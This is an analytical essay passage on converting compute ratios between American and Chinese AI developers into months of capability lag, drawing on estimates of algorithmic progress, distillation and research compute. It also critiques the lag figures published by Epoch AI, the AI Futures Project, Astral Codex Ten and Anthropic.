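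*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this more gradually. Each month the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining capability gap by picking up the leader's methods. The second contribution shrinks as the gap closes. A follower that stays six months behind a moving leader reaches the leader's present level in six months. If the leader halts, the same follower needs 12 months in the paper's main example, which implies that about 80% of its progress had come from the leader. Gan took the 6 and 12 months from a published scenario, so the 80% follows from those assumptions and is not a measurement.

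Another difference is that compute in that model determines how fast a developer's research advances, while in the formula above it determines the level a developer can reach at a given moment. Gan assumes that four times the research compute makes research twice as fast. Without any help from the leader's methods, a follower six months behind a halted leader catches up in 4.4 months with equal compute, in 6 months with half as much, and, by the same equation, in about 11 months with a tenth.

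### Capability beyond effective compute

The derivation assumes that a developer's capability depends only on effective compute and that A is the same for both sides. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against a common A. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the scale of training. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, two such scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a log scale.

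If this holds for current methods, part of what analysts record as algorithmic progress is a by-product of the leader's growing compute, and a developer with less compute gets less of it. If half of ln A comes from scale, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has about a twenty-fifth of its effective compute, and the lag in the worked example rises from 11 months to between 15 and 16. If all of ln A comes from scale, the lag is 20 months, the same as with no algorithmic progress.

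The experiments are a weak basis for choosing between these figures. The largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's leading models, and the study's measurements did not include the effect of better data. The experiments do show that the shared-methods formula can understate the lag even when the laggard knows everything the leader knows.

Distillation, by contrast, shortens the lag. A laggard that trains on the outputs of the leader's model gains some of the benefit of the leader's compute without having to use that much itself. Epoch AI guesses that this narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. If distillation made the laggard's compute go three times as far, the effective ratio would fall from 10 to 3.3 and the lag from 11 months to 6. The benefit shrinks as the laggard approaches the model it is copying, so the formula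 cannot be used to predict that distillation alone will take the laggard past the leader.

Training compute also depends on how a developer divides its chips between experiments and final training runs. A company that can learn from the leader's results should need fewer experiments, which leaves more compute for the final run. If the leader put 10% of its compute into final runs and the laggard 20%, a tenfold ratio in total compute would be only fivefold in training compute, and the lag would be 8 months instead of 11. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the spending of three companies. The Chinese developer MiniMax fitted it and its competitor Z.ai did not, so the evidence was inconclusive.

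### From countries to projects

A national compute ratio can give the wrong lag for leading projects because countries concentrate their chips to different degrees. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, estimated that the US had about 5 times as much AI computing power as China in 2025. By its figures, OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced chips and DeepSeek had barely 1%, so OpenAI had at least 5 to 10 times as many. At the growth rates in the worked example, the national ratio gives a lag of 8 months and the company ratio gives 8 to 11 months.

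The same group also considered a scenario in which China pools most of its chips in one national project with 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the largest American company. The American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, which the formula converts into a lag of two to three months. Comparing leading projects instead of whole countries can therefore change the result by more than most disagreements about the number of chips.

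The developer with the most compute does not always have the best model. Epoch AI judges that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. The US frontier at any moment is the best result from several competing companies, so a formula with a single leader leaves out the advantage of having several attempts.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems take over more of AI research, growth rates will rise, and a lag in months will become a poor measure of the gap in capability. In Gan's model, for example, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates so much that the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A follower half the scale behind is therefore about 15 months behind when the leader is at the midpoint, but only about 3 months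 behind when the leader reaches the end.

How the lag changes depends on whether the laggard speeds up too. Redwood Research guesses that a company would make about five years' worth of progress in the first year after fully automating its research. At 15-fold growth a year, that is roughly a millionfold increase in effective compute. If both sides accelerated together, a tenfold compute ratio would soon correspond to a lag of only two months.

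If only the leader accelerates, while the laggard keeps growing 15-fold a year, the backward-looking lag rises from 10 months to only 12 after a year, because the leader passed the laggard's new level within weeks of starting to accelerate. By then, however, the forward-looking lag has grown to five years.

The leader could pull away like this even if the compute ratio stayed the same, since Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more AI researchers. Adding researchers would bring diminishing returns, because they would have to share the chips needed for experiments. The AI Futures Project calculated that a thousandfold increase in research talent would speed up progress only 25-fold. The laggard would also probably learn some of the new methods. If new methods reached the laggard after a year and the leader's methods kept improving at the same pace, the forward-looking lag would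 be little more than a year instead of five.

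## How algorithmic progress lets a developer with less compute catch up

Converting a compute gap into a time lag requires a value for A, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and published values range from about 2 to 60. Part of this spread comes from poor data, and part comes from researchers measuring different things. Some measure how fast the leading developer improves its methods, while others measure how fast the compute needed to match that developer falls for everyone else.

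### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Frontier progress is the gain the leading developer gets from better methods at a given level of compute. It is hard to measure because nobody has trained a model with, for example, 2020 methods and 2025 compute, which would show how much methods improved between those years. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate, or fit a statistical model to systems that companies have released.

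Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Measuring it requires only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. If one company reaches a score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reaches the same score a year later with 10²⁴ FLOP, catch-up progress at that score was tenfold.

Matching a known result usually takes less compute than reaching it first. The follower knows that the result is possible and roughly which approach works, so it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. It can also train on text generated by the leader's model. The leader may have been in a hurry and used more compute than necessary, leaving inefficiencies that the follower can easily avoid.

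The forward-looking lag depends on catch-up progress, because the follower is trying to reach a capability the leader already has. The backward-looking lag depends on frontier progress, the rate at which the leader advanced with nobody ahead of it to copy.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Anson Ho and colleagues derived it in 2024 using data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for the yearly factor, so the estimate does not rule out a much faster rate.

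The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's December 2025 analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher combined Epoch AI's training compute estimates for about 80 models released between March 2023 and September 2025 with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, Scher identified the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. A straight line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell.

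The twelve resulting lines gave rates from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, with a median of 16. Scher also used weights chosen by judgement to calculate a weighted mean of 57 (rounded to 60 in the title). Levels of 50 points or more got no weight because each had at most two models to fit a line through.

The weighted mean depends heavily on the line for 45 points, which falls 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the same weights give a mean of about 25. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, but methods had not become many times better in that week. When Scher removed both Grok 3 and Meta's very large Llama 3.1-405B from the data, the weighted mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so these two models do not explain the whole result. The median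 is still the safer number.

Many of the best closed models are missing from the data because their developers publish too little for anyone to estimate the models' compute. Their absence can bias the result in either direction. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier, and if it used less compute, including it would make the line for that level less steep. Including later closed models that used little compute would make the lines steeper.

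Two other problems probably make the estimate too high. Developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks, so a newer model with the same score may be worse at other work. Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to use, because they write long chains of thought before they answer. In Scher's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with an eleventh of the training compute. But it wrote about seven times as much text on the same benchmarks, and Scher estimates that the run cost about $38 instead of $3.40. The extra computation would be a burden for a developer short of chips for serving users.

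Scher gave the forecast of 20× for the coming year an 80% range of 2× to 200×. Most other estimates are lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied a similar method to a different capability index and got a median of about 10×, with a range of 2× to 400×, though it calls the method quite unreliable. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated about 6.3× in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. Policy writers sometimes cite the entire range, as *The Closing Window* (2026) does with "3× to 60×".

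Nanochat, a small open training program, is an example at the low end. It can train a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original, a 600-fold fall in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of 100 for better methods and data, or slightly less than a doubling each year. GPT-2 had none of the later training stages that account for much recent progress, so this rate is a better guide to pre-training than to today's reasoning models.

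The table below puts these rates into the forward-looking formula, ln R / ln(L × A), for a laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10) whose compute grows threefold a year (L = 3).

| Yearly fall in compute needed (A) | Where the value comes from | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Scher's forecast | 15 months |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 13 months |
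| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 8 months |
| 16 | Scher's median | 7 months |
| 60 | Scher's weighted mean | 5 months |
| 200 | High end of Scher's forecast | 4 months |

Raising A, the rate of algorithmic progress, from 3 to 60 shortens the lag from 13 months to 5. Rates above 60 would make little practical difference, because a new training run alone takes perhaps three months.

An analyst who uses a measured catch-up rate should not add a separate diffusion delay, because the data already include the time developers took to learn the methods. The resulting lag may still understate how long a particular developer needs. Scher's lines follow the most efficient model from any developer in the world, including small models from the leading companies, so a Chinese developer that is good but not the most efficient would need longer.

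### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The formula assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute for everyone. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) question this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by dividing innovations into two classes. A compute-independent innovation saves a similar share of compute in small and large training runs. A compute-dependent innovation helps in large runs but has little effect, or even does harm, in small ones.

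They measure each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much. From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, a design in which only a few parts of the model work on each piece of text. They class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations they examined brought much smaller gains, of up to about 1.7 each.

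An experiment to test the distinction used nanoGPT, a compact open-source version of GPT-2, to train models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The experiment added one method at a time and measured how many steps the model needed to match the baseline's final prediction error.

| Method added | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
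|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a stable range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of words) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (reduces memory traffic on the chip) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (uses less memory to relate words to each other) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
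| Sparse attention (relates each word to only some of the others) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but it shows almost no gain because the measure counts operations rather than time.

The two compute-dependent methods were less compute-efficient than the baseline in the smaller model and nearly as efficient in the larger one. This improvement with size fits the theory, but neither method surpassed the baseline's efficiency, and today's leading models are thousands of times larger. The reported numbers also conflict, because both methods reached a lower error than the baseline in the larger model, which should have given them gains of at least 1. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. If that continued at larger scales, these methods would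 help small developers more than large ones.

The main evidence that algorithmic progress helps large developers more is the history of the transformer. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains to compute-dependent innovations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of training methods improved about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for a run of the size typical in 2023, but only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case of scale dependence, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, so if compute stops growing, capability eventually does too.

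These results imply a clear advantage for a large company over a university laboratory. They matter much less between a leading American developer and a Chinese one with a tenth of its compute, because the runs that Gundlach and colleagues compare differ in compute by a factor of about a million. At the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for those experiments, a tenfold gap in compute makes the transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.6 times smaller for the developer with less compute. The transformer was also an exceptional case, as most of the later changes they tested did not depend on scale. Leading Chinese developers are also large enough to use the important compute-dependent methods, and Josephson notes that the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent.

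Measured algorithmic progress can come entirely from training larger models, in which case a developer with less compute can't catch up by waiting. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers with mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer. The comparison with the LSTM suggests rapid algorithmic progress, even though every model in the series uses the same algorithm and a developer whose compute stays constant gains nothing. Scher's method avoids this error because it compares the compute that real models used to reach the same score.

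Better data may help smaller developers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained small models on each combination. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, well below the usual estimate of 3. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

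Anyone can use these text collections for free. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments in which models practise tasks. A smaller company cannot easily match that spending, so the advantage from public data may not extend to the later stages of training.

### Finding new methods takes compute too

A developer with less compute could make up for it by inventing better methods, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that three companies each spent most of their R&D compute budget on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

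| Company and period | Spending on research and training compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

By these figures, OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax overall, but only 15 times as much on final training runs. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the previous section's example, using the smaller ratio shortens the backward-looking lag by about four months. For Z.ai, the ratio falls only from 23 to 18, which shortens the lag by about one month.

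MiniMax's high share depends on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu could narrow its training cost only to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, close to that of the other two companies. The figures also measure spending rather than computing. Final runs account for a larger share of the computing, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. This evidence suggests that both Chinese companies still pay for many experiments of their own, despite copying the leaders.

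In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, then looked up the experiments in the original papers to see how much compute each innovation needed. Researchers limited to eight H100 chips could still have developed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett infers that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

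This conflicts with Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The clearest counterexample is the transformer, whose inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which are much weaker than the H100. Sanderson and colleagues themselves accept that researchers may discover a compute-dependent method in small experiments and see its full benefit only later.

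However, Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at large scale, and it gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required also rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend in hardware continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

Experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s count as small today, yet they are large enough to show which methods will work at full scale. A large Chinese developer can run experiments of this size, but fewer at once, so Josephson expects rich laboratories to keep an advantage. A company that can test ten times as many ideas should find more good ones, although probably not ten times as many.

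Epoch AI also doubts that developers with less compute will innovate faster. These developers have a stronger incentive to save compute, and they lose less if a risky method fails. But OpenAI and Google developed transformer-based language models, the laws that relate performance to compute, and reasoning models. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

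### How methods reach other developers

Most of the methods in any one model come from outside the developer that built it. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. DeepSeek's true share may be even lower, because companies tend to cite their own work. Competitors can learn such methods from published papers, and they can study the finished design of an open-weight model and build on it directly.

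Developers can also reconstruct a method from very little information. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, academics who knew only the outline of its design built a similar system within seven months. Epoch AI estimates that their system used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, but it scored 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

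Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, but the richest companies also hire talent away from everyone else. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Papers and open-weight models help both sides, since American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and inspect its models. A method that everyone adopts doesn't change the compute ratio, but it still shortens the lag in months.

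Distillation mostly helps the developer that is behind. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. For broad capabilities in newer models, Epoch AI expects only the severalfold savings mentioned earlier.

Distillation does not require much data. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The results depended on the size of the smaller model and on the subject. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 62% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA. Math scores alone would therefore overstate how much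 a small model can learn from distillation.

The most detailed evidence of distillation by Chinese companies comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accuses three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

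Epoch AI roughly assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens. That is over 30 times as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1 and could noticeably improve a model. DeepSeek's exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion tokens, but some of them asked Claude to grade answers, and such grading can be useful in training even in small amounts.

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records that outsiders cannot check. It competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. Its claim that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models may be right, but the number of exchanges does not show how much a model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the Chinese developers could do for their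 own models.

Distillation also cannot replace all of the leader's training. Reasoning models usually learn through large-scale trial and error, so a follower still needs chips and practice tasks for this stage. The follower can distill only models it can access, so if a leading company uses a new model internally for six months before selling access, distillation from that model is delayed by six months.

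## What published conversions assume

Few analysts who publish a lag in months explain how they got it from a compute ratio. The best-known attempts give both numbers but leave out the growth rate that connects them, so readers have to infer it. The comparisons below use the example rates from the derivation, in which each year the leader's compute grows fourfold and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If a published lag is longer than the formula gives at those rates, its author either expects slower progress or assumes that something besides compute holds China back.

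### From five times the compute to three to six months

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, defends a scenario in which China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028. It uses an estimate that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, a fivefold ratio that would convert into about eight months of lag. The scenario's lag is shorter because it assumes that from 2026 China pools two thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's total, while the largest American company has 15–20%.

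The resulting ratio of 1.5 to 2 converts to a lag of only two to three months at the example's growth rates. The Project gives three to six months but publishes no calculation for this step. The same ratios would produce its figure if the leader's effective compute grew only four- to fivefold a year, about as fast as compute alone grows in the example.

The simplest explanation for the difference is a delay in copying methods. The Project thinks that algorithmic secrets leak easily, but using a leaked method to train a model still takes time. The formula gives a lag of 3.3 to 4.7 months if new methods reach the Chinese project three months late, and 4.6 to 6 months if they arrive six months late. A delay of about six months would therefore account for the whole difference.

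China's share of the world's chips may also be smaller than the Project assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. If China pooled two thirds of its share, the American leader would have 2.25 to 3 times as much compute, and the lag would be four to five months with no delay. However, Epoch AI counts chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

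The most doubtful assumption is that China pools its compute in one project. If it had got only halfway by the time of the comparison, with 5% of the world's compute in that project, the ratio would be between 3 and 4 and the lag five to seven months. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A national project could spread over many sites, but a gap that large at a major Huawei site gives little reason to think pooling is far advanced.

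In the scenario, China also steals American methods and even finished models, which would shorten the lag by saving China some of the training. The Project expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027 and 2028, which would also shorten the lag in months if both sides benefited.

### From ten times the compute to one or two years

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold compute advantage equals a lead of about one to two years, or half to one model generation (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). Alexander does not derive the rule. The formula gives 11 months for the same ratio.

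A tenfold advantage equals one year if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and two years if it grows only about 3.2-fold (√10) a year. The one-year figure is close to the example rates, but the two-year figure doesn't allow for any algorithmic progress. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in 20 months even without better methods.

The comparison with model generations may explain the longer figure. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart, so half a generation took a little over 14 months. But version numbers are an unreliable measure of progress, because OpenAI decides which model to call GPT-5, and it released several models stronger than GPT-4, including o1, in between.

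Alexander assumes that most advances by one country quickly reach the other, so a slow spread of methods cannot explain the two years either. Alexander also finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2 use compute more efficiently than American models. Both points match the formula's simplest case, in which the two sides use the same methods.

Alexander uses the ratio to judge American policies. Safety rules like those legislators were considering might add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. By the rule of thumb, that would shorten the US lead by three to six days. Alexander also cites a scenario in which large exports of advanced chips cut the American advantage in newly added compute to 1.7-fold. If the ratio for all compute fell that far, the lead would shrink from one or two years to between three and six months.

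That comparison of policies does not depend on the growth rate. Reducing the US compute advantage from 10 times to 1.7 times always shortens the lead by almost 90 times as much as reducing it from 10 times to 9.8 times, because a faster or slower growth rate changes both losses in the same proportion. Alexander's conclusion that export policy matters far more than the safety rules therefore holds even if the rule of thumb is off by a factor of two.

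The essay's larger numbers are less convincing. Alexander says China hopes that smuggled chips and stolen technology will keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. By the rule of thumb, a four-year gap requires a compute ratio of at least 100. Ending all smuggling would raise the American advantage in new chips from about 10 to 31, which converts to a gap of one and a half to three years. The rest of a four-year gap would have to come from cutting China off from American methods, which the essay describes as hard to keep secret.

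### Leads that depend on American policy

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington tightens chip controls, stops smuggling and remote access, and disrupts distillation, leaving American models 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that American models led by "at least several months" when it wrote the paper.

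The paper gives no calculation for any of these figures. Its only overall compute ratio comes from a study that expects the United States to have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens access restrictions. At the example rates, the formula converts that ratio into a lag of just under 12 months, roughly the lower end of Anthropic's range. The upper end would require effective compute to grow only 3.3-fold a year.

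However, the US lead that Anthropic describes is forward-looking. In its first scenario, American companies release new models in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The forward-looking formula depends on how fast China's compute grows, and stricter controls would slow that growth. With a ratio of 11 and shared methods, the lag is 13 months if Chinese compute triples each year, and 24 months if it grows by only about 10% a year.

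A second way to reach the upper end is to count compute's effect on research. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds because it also speeds up the search for better methods. Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research gives a rough idea of the effect. With an eleventh of the compute, Chinese developers would improve their methods 1.4-fold a year instead of threefold. If their compute still tripled each year, they would need 20 months to reach the leader's present level. This estimate assumes that no American methods reach them, which is much more than any export control could ensure.

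The paper also cites a forecast that Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, the same forecast McGuire gives for CFR in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If treated as compute ratios of 25 and 50, these figures convert to lags of 16 and 19 months, in the middle of Anthropic's range. But they compare two companies' yearly output and leave out the imported, smuggled and rented chips that Chinese developers already use. They could approximate the national ratio only after years of strict enforcement.

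For the second scenario, the formula gives a lead of three to four months if the United States has about twice China's effective compute. Distillation would reduce a sixfold compute ratio to twofold if it made Chinese compute three times as effective, which is within the severalfold benefit that Epoch AI considers plausible. On these assumptions, ending distillation would add about five months to the lead, while raising the compute ratio from 6 to 11 would add only three. Anthropic combines both measures in one scenario, so its 12 to 24 months cannot be used to estimate the effect of chip controls alone.

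Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because it competes with the Chinese developers that the controls would weaken and needs many of the same advanced chips. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company was again urging tighter controls in July 2026. Anthropic's interest does not make its estimate wrong, but outsiders cannot check the estimate without the missing calculation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published explicit arithmetic about DeepSeek in January 2025, but the 2028 paper does not use it to derive a lead.

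### Matching compute by date

Another method finds the date when American developers had as much compute as Chinese developers have now. Hannah Petrovic used it in a 2026 essay for the newsletter Exponential View. According to AgentWiki's summary of the essay, *Chinese Training Compute (End 2025) vs US Training Compute (Mid-2023)*, Chinese laboratories had about as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American ones had in mid-2023. From this, Petrovic expects a lag of two to three years, but finds Chinese models only six to eight months behind. Another summary, PulseAugur's *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls*, attributes the difference to a culture of efficiency that export controls created.

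The expected lag of two to three years is too long because it leaves out algorithmic progress. A Chinese laboratory with mid-2023 amounts of compute could still use the methods of late 2025. At fourfold growth a year, American compute grew 32-fold in the 30 months from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. With methods improving threefold a year on both sides, the formula converts that ratio into a lag of 17 months. Algorithmic progress therefore explains more than half of the apparent puzzle without any special Chinese efficiency.

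The remaining nine to eleven months need another explanation. Faster algorithmic progress could account for them alone only if methods improved between 45-fold and 256-fold a year, and even the low end of that range is near the top of the published estimates. But several smaller effects could combine to explain them. If distillation makes Chinese compute go three times as far, the lag falls to 11 months, and if methods also improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, it falls to about eight. This calculation may count some of the benefit of distillation twice, since Epoch AI's tenfold rate describes how fast followers catch up. It still shows that a short lag is weak evidence that Chinese methods are superior.

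In January 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the top Chinese models would take two years to reach the other group's trend line. This, too, is the time needed to match an amount of compute. If methods improve threefold a year, matching the capability would take only 12 months.

### Lags stated without a conversion

Many published estimates of the lag look similar but are not calculated from a compute ratio. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese generative models were probably three to six months behind. It considered compute along with funding, regulation, talent, model performance and the spread of technology, but did not calculate the lag from the compute gap. The AI Futures Project also gives three to six months, but the match therefore does not confirm its conversion. Recorded Future was also describing May 2025, while the Project was describing a future in which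 China has pooled its chips.

In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the lag at "several months or more" and cited the American lead on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and long tasks. He named limited compute as a constraint on Chinese developers but did not estimate how much of the lag it explains. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months and links it to export controls, a crackdown on distillation and the state of China's own chips.

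### Objections to the conversion

Some analysts who emphasise the compute gap don't convert it into months. A RAND essay, which ChinaTalk also published as *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, predicts that Chinese models will match American ones despite a roughly tenfold American compute advantage. It argues that the advantage will show up in the number of AI workers each country can run. If both countries had equally good models and each running copy needed the same compute, the United States could run ten times as many copies, which would be a large practical advantage even with no lag in model quality.

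The same essay predicts that controls will matter more for training as clusters grow. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with higher energy use and harder engineering.

CSIS distrusts national totals, including its own estimate that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3. The formula would convert this ratio into a lag of five to six months, but the result would mean little because the estimate counts a weak H20 the same as a much faster American chip and excludes smuggled and rented compute. CSIS prefers to compare leading laboratories, based on the same reasoning that leads the AI Futures Project to a short lag.

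IFP describes the consequences of its ratios in words, saying it expects a large compute advantage to let the United States train more advanced models, support more AI companies and run more AI agents. For compute produced in 2026, the formula would give a lag of 15 to 19 months without exports or smuggling, and one to nine months with unrestricted H200 exports. But IFP's ratios cover one year's production, so these lags would be right only if the ratios stayed the same until new chips made up most of both countries' stocks.

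Epoch AI doubts that greater efficiency can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, and it thought the gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years. It does not give a figure in months because the longer-term outlook depends on export controls, smuggling, rentals and China's own chip production. A single conversion hides this dependence because it fixes all the growth rates in advance.

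A more recent objection is that today's lag, and any conversion that assumes steady growth, could give the wrong answer about how soon China would catch up if American companies agreed to slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If American progress slowed, the second part would slow too.

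### Why the answers differ

The table compares the explicit conversions. The last column uses the example rates and assumes that both sides have the same methods.

| Source | Compute ratio | Published lag | Yearly growth in effective compute that this implies | Lag from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1.5–2, between leading projects | 3–6 months | 4–5 times | 2–3 months |
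| Astral Codex Ten | 10, between countries | 12–24 months | 3–10 times | 11 months |
| Anthropic, tighter controls | 11, between countries | 12–24 months | 3–11 times | 12 months |
| Anthropic, looser controls | None given | A few months | Cannot be calculated | 3–4 months if the ratio is about 2 |
| Exponential View, as summarised by AgentWiki | About 32, inferred from a 30-month difference in compute | 24–36 months | About 4 times, from compute alone | 17 months |
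| Epoch AI, January 2025 | About 8, between top models | 24 months, to match compute only | 2.9 times, from compute alone | 12 months, looking forward |

The choice of whom to compare has the largest effect. One estimate seems several times as long as the other almost entirely because one compares a pooled Chinese project with a single American company and the other compares the two countries. Alexander's rule of thumb, applied to the AI Futures Project's ratios of 1.5 to 2, gives two to seven months, which includes the Project's own range. The two estimates are therefore compatible, which is less surprising given that Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario the Project was defending.

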